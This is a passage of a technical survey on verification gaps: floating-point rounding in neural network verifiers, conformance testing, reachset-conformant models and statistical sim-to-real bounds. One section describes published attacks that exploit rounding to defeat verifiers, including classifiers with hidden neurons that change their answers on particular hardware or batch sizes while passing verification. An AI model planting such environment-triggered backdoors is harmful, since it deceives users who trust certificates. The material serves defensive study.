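With learned components, the mismatch can be in the arithmetic itself. Researchers call the previous section's claim about small pixel changes "robustness". For an image x and a distance ε, the claim is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. Physical devices use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result after each operation.

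The order of addition can then change the answer, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate with powers of two. In the common 32-bit format, the whole numbers just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 are available only in steps of two. Suppose a neuron has to add 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

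In the first line, the format can't represent the exact sum, 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it down and loses the 1. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, which leaves the 1. The 64-bit format gives 1 in both orders, but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

A neuron's output is a sum of this kind, often with hundreds of terms, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. Someone who verifies a network from its file usually can't find out the order, because standard exchange formats such as ONNX leave out these details (Manino, Farias and colleagues, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). *TorchLean* (2026) adds that a network's meaning may change each time someone converts it to another format for verification.

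Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They trained small image classifiers and checked them with MIPVerify, which is meant to give a definite answer in every case. They dimmed a photograph until the network only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check on it, then found the permitted alteration that brought the network closest to changing its answer. Finally, they made random changes of less than a millionth to the altered image's pixels until rounding changed the network's answer.

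They tried this on 64 images with each of five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. All five methods failed at least a few times. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed most often, in 32 of its 64 cases.

Jia and Rinard had chosen images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found violations for unaltered test images. They exploited rounding errors in calculating the certificate, which can make the certified distance slightly too large.

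### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that behave well on one machine and badly on another. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and hid a few extra neurons in it. One of these computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. If the result shows that the network is running in the chosen environment, the other neurons change its answers. Here is the accuracy of one such network with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux:

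| Images processed at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on a graphics processor (GPU), the network gets nearly every image wrong when it receives them one at a time, but is almost always right when it receives ten at once.

The team tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the backdoor in the table but missed one triggered by a change of precision. They also missed the hardest backdoor based on the order of addition, although it did not activate in any of the eight environments the team tried.

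Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network doesn't compute in exact arithmetic. Verification can work if the deployment environment uses a fixed precision and order of addition, and the verifier follows both exactly.

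Someone has to plant these backdoors, so they matter most to a company that accepts a supplier's network because it has a certificate. The best evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). The paper examines a certifier that James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Murray had formally verified in earlier work, and that does its own calculations exactly. The certifier approves an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than Lε, where L is a limit on how fast that lead can change as the image changes. L is usually an overestimate, so the extra margin might have been enough to offset the rounding.

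Murray found false certificates on all three of the networks originally used to evaluate the certifier, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found none. That search doesn't rule out false certificates at those distances, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters for honestly trained networks of this kind.

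Murray then altered the digit-recognition network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In floating point, rounding affects the small true signal as it did the 1 in the example above. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the certificates were now false. For a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

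### Bringing the proof and the machine together

To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires a larger lead. On the digit network, this lowers the share of test images both classified correctly and certified only from 95.40% to 95.31%. On the colour photographs, the share falls from 35.95% to 27.52%, even with extra measurements to tighten the bound. Murray's theory does not yet cover specialised accelerators. The program that issues the certificates is separate and has not been verified, and Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs at this kind of boundary between proved and unproved code.

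Another option is to change the machine to fit the model. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and signals to values spaced at fixed steps, so that every exact result is a multiple of a known amount. If that amount is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes early work on circuits that would implement real-number arithmetic directly, so that a proof about real numbers would apply to the device.

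Most verifiers still assume real arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, among them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the organisers had to change the rules because of rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. They now require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly, and they run the network themselves with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could still get a different verdict on another implementation.

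## Formal tests of whether a model contains the real system's behaviour

A proof about a model carries over to the machine if the machine does only what the model allows, or departs from the model by no more than a known amount. Control engineers define both conditions exactly, so they can test a particular model against a particular machine.

### Closeness in time and value

Most models in industry are deterministic, so they predict a single course of events for given starting conditions and inputs. No real machine follows that prediction exactly. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore treat conformance as a distance between the outputs of the model and those of the implementation. They start both in the same conditions, give them the same inputs, and compare the recorded outputs.

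They call two recordings (τ, ε)-close if every sample in each recording has a partner in the other that is near it in both time and value. In the form that Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016), in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, give it, a sample y at time t needs a partner y′ at some time s with

|t − s| ≤ τ and |y − y′| ≤ ε.

If testers can see the system switch modes, as when a car changes gear, the partners must also come after the same number of switches. The test allows slack in time because real clocks drift and real components respond late.

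Suppose a drone approaches a wall and backs away again. A simulator predicts its distance from the wall every tenth of a second, and an accurate external instrument measures the real distance at the same moments:

| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (mm) | 400 | 340 | 280 | 240 | 270 | 330 | 330 |
| Real (mm) | 400 | 390 | 330 | 275 | 225 | 260 | 320 |

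Readings taken at the same moment differ by up to 70 mm, but the real drone is mostly one step behind the model. With τ = 0.1 s, every reading in each recording is within 15 mm of a reading in the other taken at most 0.1 s earlier or later. For example, the real 225 mm at 0.4 s pairs with the model's 240 mm at 0.3 s. The recordings are therefore close for τ = 0.1 s and ε = 15 mm.

If the engineers have proved that the model never comes within 215 mm of the wall, every reading in the model's recording is at least 215 mm. Each real reading is at most 15 mm lower than its partner in that recording, so it is at least 200 mm. To guarantee a margin of 200 mm in reality, the engineers have to prove a margin of 200 + ε mm on the model.

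Deadlines shift by τ. To guarantee that the real drone gets back to 300 mm by 0.6 s, the engineers have to prove that the model gets back to 315 mm by 0.5 s. If the drone must keep its distance between 2 and 3 seconds, the model must do so between 1.9 and 3.1 seconds, because the point in the model's run that matches a point in the drone's may lie just outside the interval. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives general rules for taking a formula that the original model satisfies, written in a logic for requirements with deadlines, and rewriting it as one that the derived system satisfies.

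The margins add up across a chain of models. If a simple model is within 0.1 s and 15 mm of a detailed one, and the detailed one is within 0.05 s and 10 mm of the drone, then the simple model is only guaranteed to be within 0.15 s and 25 mm of the drone. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi prove a result of this type for systems that also exchange discrete signals, such as a thermostat's "on" and "off".

Abbas and colleagues argue that engineers often cannot test the drone directly against its requirements, because they may not be able to observe enough of how a supplier's component behaves, and because many requirements exist only in plain-language test plans. A complex machine also does many things that nobody specified. If it behaves much like a model that the engineers trust, they have some reason to trust its unspecified behaviour too.

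The hard part is finding values of τ and ε that hold for every input. Abbas and colleagues look for an input that makes the model and the implementation behave differently, using simulated annealing, a partly random search that can escape local optima. Finding such an input gives engineers a concrete case to debug, but failing to find one gives only probabilistic assurance that none exists. The search provides a lower bound on the greatest distance between the two systems, whereas a proof about the model needs an upper bound to carry over to all inputs. Without that upper bound, the proof carries over exactly for recorded runs but only by extrapolation for others.

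### Keeping events in order

(τ, ε)-closeness allows readings to be matched out of order. Suppose testers read the position of a brake valve every tenth of a second, with 0 for closed and 1 for open. The model gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and the real valve gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Every reading has an exact match in the other recording at most one step away, so the recordings are close for τ = 0.1 s and any ε, even though the real valve opened twice and the model's valve opened only once.

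Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a stricter measure that rules this out. It lets the tester stretch and compress the time axis of one recording, but not cut or fold it, so all events stay in order. If r is such a retiming, the distance between recordings x and y is

D(x, y) = min over r of max( max over t of |r(t) − t|, max over t of |x(r(t)) − y(t)| ).

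The first term is the largest shift in time and the second is the largest remaining difference in value. Engineers scale the two so that one number can cover both. In the valve example, the model's recording only rises, so stretching it in time cannot reproduce the dip in the real recording. The mismatch is at least half the valve's full travel.

Because the order of events is preserved, a requirement keeps its logical structure when it carries over, and only the numbers in it become looser. This includes requirements that relate the times of several events. Some implementations do change the order, and engineers then have to settle for the weaker guarantees of (τ, ε)-closeness. Deshmukh and colleagues also add twice the largest interpolation error to the distance, to allow for what the two systems may do between samples.

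In one of their case studies, two models differed only in the numerical method that solved their equations. The outputs still differed enough to break a requirement on settling time, the time a system takes to become steady after a change. A model gap can therefore appear between two versions of the same simulation, before any hardware is involved. Other researchers have measured Skorokhod distances on a test track, as a later section describes.

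### Models that predict a set of outcomes

Instead of predicting one course of events and adding a margin, a model can predict a reachable set, which is all the outputs it allows at a given time. For a braking car this might be every speed between 61 and 66 km/h after one second. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if, at every time step k and in every possible test case,

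Y_k(real system) ⊆ Y_k(model),

where Y_k is the reachable set at step k. A test case here means a starting state and a sequence of inputs.

If no output in the model's set is unsafe, then no output of the real system is unsafe, because the model's set contains them all. This containment is also necessary if safety proofs are to carry over for every definition of "unsafe". If the real system could produce an output that the model excludes, and that output were defined as unsafe, a proof could correctly show that the model is safe even though the real system is not. Reachset conformance is therefore a precise version of the bridging claim from the section on why a proof cannot establish that its model is right, restricted to what can happen at each single moment.

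That restriction matters for some requirements. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates it with a pendulum, and the example here is a slightly modified version. In the model, a random push moves the pendulum to the left or to the right, where it stays for the next step. The real pendulum can cross to the other side before the next step. The model is reachset-conformant because both pendulums have the same two possible positions at each step. However, the real pendulum can violate the requirement that it stay on the side where it started, which the model always satisfies.

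To transfer requirements about sequences of events, engineers need trace conformance, meaning the model can reproduce every complete output recording of the real system. Simulation conformance is stricter still, since the model must also reproduce the system's internal states, which somebody has to measure. In simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff found that reachset-conformant models could not reproduce any of the new recordings in full, although nearly all of the individual outputs lay inside the models' reachable sets. The trace-conformant models could reproduce at least 97% of the recordings on average, with reachable sets of almost the same size. Reachset conformance is still enough for a requirement such as "never hit the wall".

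### Building a conformant model from measurements

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build such models in three steps.

They begin with an ordinary deterministic model, either written by hand or fitted to data.

Next, they add uncertain quantities to the equations, each with a limit on its size. One might stand for a disturbance acting on the machine and another for noise in a sensor. The model now predicts a set of possible outputs instead of a single one.

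The third step is to choose the limits. The reachable sets have to contain every measurement from the tests but should otherwise be as small as possible. Choosing the limits this way is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

A toy case shows how it works. Suppose that in tests of a drone, the model's prediction of its position was wrong by up to 3 cm after one step, 4 cm after two and 5 cm after three. The engineers allow a disturbance of at most a at each step, which accumulates, and sensor noise of at most b, which doesn't. After k steps the reachable set extends ka + b to either side of the prediction. The program has to minimise

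(a + b) + (2a + b) + (3a + b) = 6a + 3b

subject to a + b ≥ 3, 2a + b ≥ 4 and 3a + b ≥ 5. The answer is a = 1 and b = 2, which fits all three errors exactly and gives a total of 12. If the engineers had put the whole error down to noise, they would have needed b = 5 and a total of 15. With disturbance alone, they would have needed a = 3 and a total of 18.

The method does not explain the error. A motor that weakens as its battery runs down and a gust of wind both make the limits larger. This lets engineers keep a simple model whose equations they understand, but the model has only been shown to contain the measurements taken so far. Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples lets engineers check reachset conformance for those samples but not prove it in general.

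### How many tests the guarantee needs

The engineers can calculate the model's coverage, which is the probability that a new test will stay inside the model's reachable sets at every step.

The simplest case has one fitted limit. Suppose the engineers run m tests, record the largest error in each, and set the limit to the largest of these. A new test exceeds the limit only if its largest error is greater than those of all m earlier tests. If the tests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the m + 1 tests is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new test exceeds the limit is therefore at most 1/(m + 1).

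With p fitted parameters, no more than p tests can determine the solution of the linear program, in the sense that removing any one of them would change it. A new test can fall outside the sets only if it would have been one of those p. This is the reasoning behind the bound that Lützow and colleagues prove:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − p/(m + 1).

If p = 10, eight tests give 1 − 10/9, which is less than zero, so they guarantee nothing. Ninety-nine tests give 90%, and 999 give 99%. To reduce the expected share of runs outside the sets to one in a million, the engineers would need about 10 million tests. Similar arithmetic makes it slow to prove a car safe by driving it. The safety proof doesn't cover runs outside the sets, but such runs are not necessarily accidents.

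The word "expected" means an average over all the possible sets of m tests, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore give a second bound that holds with a stated confidence, on the slightly stronger assumption that the tests are independent draws from one distribution. For their pendulum, which has five fitted parameters, 500 recordings are enough for 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the true coverage is lower. Coverage of 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

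Both bounds held in their experiments. They fitted the pendulum models 2,400 times with fresh data, and only five models had less coverage than the 99%-confidence bound guaranteed. That bound permits up to 24 such failures. They also fitted seven parameters to 200 recordings from a KUKA industrial robot. On average, the trace-conformant models covered about 98% of new recordings, against a guarantee of about 97%. But the new recordings were exchangeable with the old ones by design, because both were random excerpts from the same pool of movements, and exchangeability would not be assured if a factory gave its robot a new job.

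### A brake on a test bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues applied the method to a car brake in which a hydraulic unit presses the pads against a disk. The braking torque depends on the hydraulic pressure and on friction, which changes with temperature, wear and moisture. They ran eight tests. Each began with 20 gentler brake applications to prepare the surface, followed by one hard application from the equivalent of 100 km/h. They used 1.5 seconds of measurements from each hard application. The brake was wet during the preparation in one test, wet during the hard application in another, and corroded in a third.

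The conventional approach is to fit a separate deterministic model to each set of operating conditions. Here the preparation had four temperature conditions and three surface conditions, and the hard stop had four starting temperatures and two surface conditions, which makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 combinations. One deterministic model for all of them would not have been accurate. A single model fitted to six of the tests together had a mean-square error in predicting pressure more than seven times that of any model fitted to a single test.

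They then built one reachset-conformant model from the same six tests and held back the other two. The linear program ensures that the model's reachable sets contain the six tests, and they also contained both held-out tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because both held-out tests used a dry brake at a moderate starting temperature, whereas the six included the worse conditions of wet and corroded brakes.

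The guarantee is weak. The linear program chose six limits from six tests, which guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. If we also count the six parameters of the underlying deterministic model, which the team fitted to the same tests, there is no guarantee. Lützow and colleagues say that eight test cases are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but that a useful guarantee would need considerably more, covering a wider range of conditions and varying the input signals. All eight tests used the same pressure command and the same disk and pads, so they can't show how well the model would predict the brake's behaviour when a driver pumps the pedal or when the disk is different.

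The team also tried changing the system. They doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a late software update might, and recorded one new test. For part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure built up faster than the old model allowed. They did not start again from scratch but updated the limits, using a factor λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old uncertainty the new model must keep:

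- If the system has not changed, engineers set λ = 1. The sets can then only grow, so they still contain all the old measurements.
- If it has changed, they choose a smaller value, which lets the sets shrink slowly where the new data allow it. The team used 0.99 for the brake.
- With λ = 0 they discard the old data altogether.

If no measurements of the changed system exist yet, engineers can use their own judgement to widen the limits, but this gives no statistical guarantee. The updated brake model contains the new test because the team fitted it to that test. Lützow and colleagues write that this re-establishes the safety assessment, which seems too strong a claim to base on a single run. They also write that a formal guarantee after a change needs enough measurements from the changed system.

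### Joining models of components

A car maker usually buys components from several suppliers and can test the whole car only late in development. The main theorem in the brake paper is that if each component's model is reachset-conformant, the model made by joining them is too, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop.

The reasoning is simple for two components in series, such as the hydraulic unit and the friction surfaces. The model of the hydraulic unit predicts a set of pressures that contains the real pressure. The friction model takes that whole set as its input, so its output set contains the real torque. For a feedback loop, the argument proceeds one time step at a time and requires the input at each step to depend only on earlier outputs.

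The coverage bounds combine as well. A run can leave the joined model's sets only if it leaves those of at least one component, so the engineers can add up the chances of failure:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/(m + 1).

This equals the bound for a single large model with the same total number of parameters. It holds even if the components tend to fail together, whereas arguments from redundancy break down when, for example, fog blinds the camera and the laser at once. The theorem also saves work because engineers can analyse each component separately. If five components each come in four versions, engineers analyse 20 components instead of 4⁵ = 1,024 complete systems.

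However, joining models widens the sets. Each component's model has to allow for that component's worst case, and the joined model includes combinations of worst cases that may never occur together. Lützow and colleagues found this when they modelled the brake. They treated the hydraulic unit as a black box, trained a small neural network to predict its pressure, added limits on the network's error, and connected it to a separate friction model. The joined model's sets contained the measured torques but were wider than those of the original model, which was based on knowledge of the hydraulics and had all its limits sized together. The joined model also had 21 limits that had to be set from eight tests, far too many for any guarantee.

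The theorem allows the model to be fitted without testing the complete system, but it still requires knowledge of that system. The coverage bound holds only if each component's tests are exchangeable with what the component will experience once installed. A supplier who tests a hydraulic unit with smooth, slow commands learns little about how it will respond to an anti-lock system that releases and reapplies the brake several times a second.

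### Where the guarantee stops

Exchangeability is a strong condition for a machine that ages. If brake pads wear during a test programme, the last tests differ systematically from the first, and tests of a car with 100,000 km on it would differ from both. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff state that their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. They also discuss tests that engineers choose deliberately, for example to push the system hard. The bound then applies to future tests chosen in the same way, but gives no definite guarantee for ordinary use. Harsh tests may well make the model more cautious, which is often what engineers want, but they can't use the formula to calculate by how much.

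The guarantee also covers only the measurements, not the physical quantities behind them. If the developers of the Crazyflie drone had fitted a reachset-conformant model to the drone's own estimates of its distance from the wall, the model's reachable sets could have contained every estimate even though the drone was 20 mm closer to the wall than the estimates showed. They would have needed an independent instrument, such as a camera system in the room, for the error to appear in the data.

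Wide sets make safety harder to prove. One reason sets become wide is that the method approximates a nonlinear model with a linear one, then enlarges the sets to compensate for the error. In simulations of a quadrotor, this made the sets 7% to 30% larger, with the largest increases under the greatest disturbances. For the KUKA robot, the friction term changes so steeply near zero speed that the limits on the approximation error sometimes grew without bound.

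The other reason the reachable sets are wide is that one model has to cover a range of conditions. On the brake bench, the sets were almost the same for every test case. A car that relied on this model would have to allow for the braking torque of a wet or corroded disk even when the disk was clean and the road was dry. This is safe, but the car would have to follow the one in front at a greater distance on every journey. Engineers can narrow the sets by fitting separate models to wet and dry conditions, but they then need more tests and a reliable way to tell which condition applies. They can also accept a model that misses a stated share of runs, as in the probabilistic forms of conformance described in the next section.

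## Statistical bounds on the error of simulators and perception models

Engineers can use samples to estimate how often a model is wrong and how large its errors can be, then design a controller that tolerates errors of that size.

### One number for the whole gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on two real machines, a wheeled robot in the Robotarium (a remote-access testbed at Georgia Tech) and a four-legged walking robot. They used the same simple model for both, a point that moves forwards at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. For a state x and a command u, the gap is the distance between the state the robot reaches one model step later and the state f̂(x, u) that the model predicts:

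gap(x, u) = ‖real next state − f̂(x, u)‖

Nobody can measure this gap for every state and command, so the team sampled. In each trial, they sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and recorded the gap. They then left the command running for a while so that the next trial would not depend on the last. After N trials, they took the largest recorded gap as their bound, Λ.

The calculation behind the rule of three applies here, with "gap larger than Λ" in place of "failure". With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new gap exceeds Λ with probability at most ε. On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, which covers at least 99.5% of gaps with 95% confidence. For the walking robot, 100 samples gave a bound that covers 97% of gaps. The team collected 2,400 Robotarium samples in all, and the bound from the first 600 was above the 99.5th percentile of the full set.

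They then added the gap to the model as a random disturbance d at every step:

next state = f̂(x, u) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ Λ.

For each robot, they tried at least ten versions of a controller in this noisier simulation, until they found one that they could say with 95% confidence would reach its goal without a collision in at least 99% of random obstacle layouts. They then ran these controllers on the real robots without further tuning. All 40 runs on the Robotarium and all ten on the walking robot succeeded.

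These runs are encouraging, but too few to confirm a 99% success rate. At 95% confidence, 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and ten successes that it is below about 26%. The theory does not confirm a 99% success rate either, because Λ applies to a single step. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ, only about 37% of 200-step runs would stay within it. Exceeding Λ once need not cause a crash, though, and the allowance for disturbances was generous. In one step of 0.033 seconds, the modeled wheeled robot can move less than 7 mm and turn about 0.1 radians, so a disturbance of 0.198 is larger than any change a command can produce in that step.

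*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) also uses statistical tests in simulation to prepare controllers for real robots. Its method trains a neural controller while enlarging the region in which it operates safely, and uses the size of the final region as an indicator of the controller's quality before deployment. But the verified probabilities apply to the simulator and do not measure how much it differs from the real robot.

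### Gaps that vary with state and command

A single bound on a simulator's error has to cover the worst case. If a robot slips only in fast turns, a controller that uses this bound will keep the margin needed for those turns even when the robot is moving slowly in a straight line. A simulation-gap function γ(x, u) avoids this by giving a separate bound for each state x and command u.

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represent γ with a neural network. They run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator from a grid of states and commands, then train the network to stay above every recorded difference while keeping its largest value small. To cover the points between, they assume that the gap is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it can't change faster than a constant times the distance moved. If every state is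 within ε_x of a grid state and every command within ε_u of a grid command, then

gap(x, u) ≤ γ(x, u) + L₁√(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x ε_x + L_u ε_u.

L₁ limits how fast the network's output changes, and L_x and L_u limit how fast the gap itself changes.

The test used a Mecanum robot, whose wheels let it drive sideways. A controller designed with the simple model alone hit an obstacle in the detailed simulator, while one designed with the gap function reached its target. For one coordinate, the network's output at the grid points was at most 0.11, but with the published constants the other terms add about 0.2, so most of the margin covers unsampled points. A finer grid would reduce the margin, but collecting the data and training the network already took about a day and a half.

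If the constants L_x and L_u are correct, the bound is certain rather than probabilistic. But Sangeerth and Jagtap estimate them from samples, which could miss a steep change between two grid points. The gap may also jump when a wheel hits a kerb, in which case no finite constant is large enough.

An earlier version of the method, like the neural one, assumed that the simulator gives the same result every time. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, show what can go wrong when it doesn't. They took a controller designed on that assumption and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with random noise. It collided in 44 runs. Their new method repeats each combination of state and command 1,000 times and bounds the difference between the average result and the model's prediction.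 It assumes that the average changes smoothly from state to state, again in the Lipschitz sense, and that the variance of the results is at most some number V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n repeats is then wrong by more than δ with probability at most

V / (nδ²).

The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Sangeerth and colleagues give it a guarantee of 95.95%, and a second example, a pendulum, 93.8%. The settings they list for the robot do not reproduce the 95.95% figure. With V = 0.007, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives a 7% chance of error for one coordinate, but they list 0.28%. A δ of 0.05 would give 0.28%, so the listed δ may be a misprint.

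The guarantee also covers only the expected next state, and hence the average path. If a robot's runs between two pillars scatter widely, the average path can go through the middle while individual runs hit the pillars. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to work on actual trajectories.

Both papers on gap functions use a more detailed simulator, either Gazebo or the physics engine PyBullet, in place of reality. Their bounds relate a simple model M to a better model M′, and whether M′ matches the world remains an open question. Both teams leave measurements of real machines to future work. Akella and colleagues' single number is cruder, but it is better evidence about the model gap because it comes from real robots.

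An earlier approach compares how often two systems meet a requirement. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) defines two systems as conforming if, for every requirement in a chosen family, their probabilities of meeting it differ by less than c. One such family is "the engine's air-to-fuel ratio reaches its working range within t seconds", for every t. A simplified model of a Toyota engine differed so much from the detailed model that eight samples were enough to reject conformance at 95% confidence. A neural lane-keeping controller with 45 neurons per layer conformed to the conventional controller it imitated at c = 0.4 but not at c = 0.25. Conformance therefore means little unless c is stated. A tolerance of 40 percentage points is very loose for a safety requirement, and these comparisons, too, were all between models.

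### Modelling what a perception network gets wrong

Engineers have no tractable description of all the images a camera might produce for a learned perception network. They can instead write a perception contract, which states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, and prove that the whole system is safe as long as the error stays within that limit. For the Crazyflie drone, a contract might require the reported distance to be within 20 mm of the true one.

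A network that satisfies its contract in one place may violate it in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on such contracts had not investigated what happens when the visual conditions change. Their three-step method adds a check for this.

First, the team builds a model from data. They divide the possible states into tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and record the network's output. Suppose the network overestimates the distance by one tile for 20 of 200 images from one tile. The true rate is then probably between about 6% and 15%, so the model uses that interval instead of 10%. The team assumes that the controller and the equations of motion are known, and uses them to work out which tiles the system could reach next after each output. The result is an interval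 Markov decision process, a network of states in which each transition's probability is known only to lie within a range. A smaller value of the parameter α makes the ranges wider, and the intended confidence that they contain the true probabilities is 1 − α.

Second, they verify the model with a probabilistic model checker. This program gives every probability the worst value its range allows and calculates 1 − β, the lowest possible chance of meeting the safety requirement.

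Third, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the model still applies. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every way of dividing the probability among the possible reports as equally likely, and update it with the new counts. Then they draw many random sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The share of draws that lie inside a tile's ranges is the posterior probability that the model still describes that tile. In the example above, most draws will fall between 6% and 15% if the network makes the same error in 22 of 200 new images, but almost none will if it makes the error in 50 of 200. Combining the probabilities for all the tiles gives an overall figure, 1 − γ.

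### Reading the guarantee aloud

Suppose α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. For the original environment, the guarantee reads:

"We are 95% confident that at least 90% of runs are safe."

For the new environment, it reads:

"Given the new data, there is an 80% probability that at least 90% of runs are safe here."

The 90% is a proportion of runs, which differ because the camera noise varies. The 80% is a degree of belief about the environment, which fits the model either in every run or in none. The 95% describes the procedure. If the engineers repeatedly collected the training data, at least 95% of the resulting models would contain the original system.

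α does not appear in the second sentence because the engineers have now compared the model directly with the new environment. It still influences both of the other numbers. A smaller α widens the ranges, which makes the new environment more likely to fit but gives the model checker worse cases to choose from, so the verified safety falls.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 gives 0.72, a valid lower limit on the chance that the next run is safe, since it assumes that every run fails if the environment doesn't fit. But the product doesn't show whether many machines could fail together, which matters to anyone responsible for more than one. If 100 drones are sent into the new environment, there is an 80% chance that at most ten fail on average, and a 20% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply, in which case all 100 might fail together. A system with β = 0.28 and γ = 0 also has a lower limit of 0.72, but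 at most 28 of its drones would fail on average, and the whole fleet can't fail because of an environment that doesn't fit.

The remedies also differ. More data from the new environment can show whether the model fits, but it does not make any run safer. Lowering the true failure rate requires a better controller or perception network.

### Two simulated case studies

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that must travel from one corner of a square area to within 2 units of a target, in under 100 steps and without hitting the barriers beyond it. The agent knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the target's. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and α = 0.05, the verified lower bound on the probability of success ranged from 69% at the far corner to 84% close to the target. The bound was cautious, since the agent succeeded in every run in test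 data from the unchanged environment.

The team then added a fixed offset to the estimates. For four sets of data from the unchanged environment, 1 − γ was between 65% and 78%. For all ten shifted environments it was zero, and the agent's actual success rate fell from 50.5% at an offset of 2.45 to 2.5% at an offset of 3. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but Peper and colleagues had excluded offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not be certain whether those environments lay inside the model. A manufacturer would most need help with such cases, where the system is somewhat less safe but still works most of the time.

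The verified success rate also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, while 1 − γ fell from 46% to 41%. A safe system may therefore get a poor result because its model is coarse.

The second case study was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. One neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another chooses whether to push left, push right or coast. Using 1,008 tiles with 100 images each, the team verified a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two starting states. In one of these, the car starts at position 0.2, travelling at its top speed of 0.07 per step towards a goal at 0.45, about four steps away. The result does not cover the rocking that makes the task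 hard. The team validated this model only on new data with the same level of image noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a change in the images.

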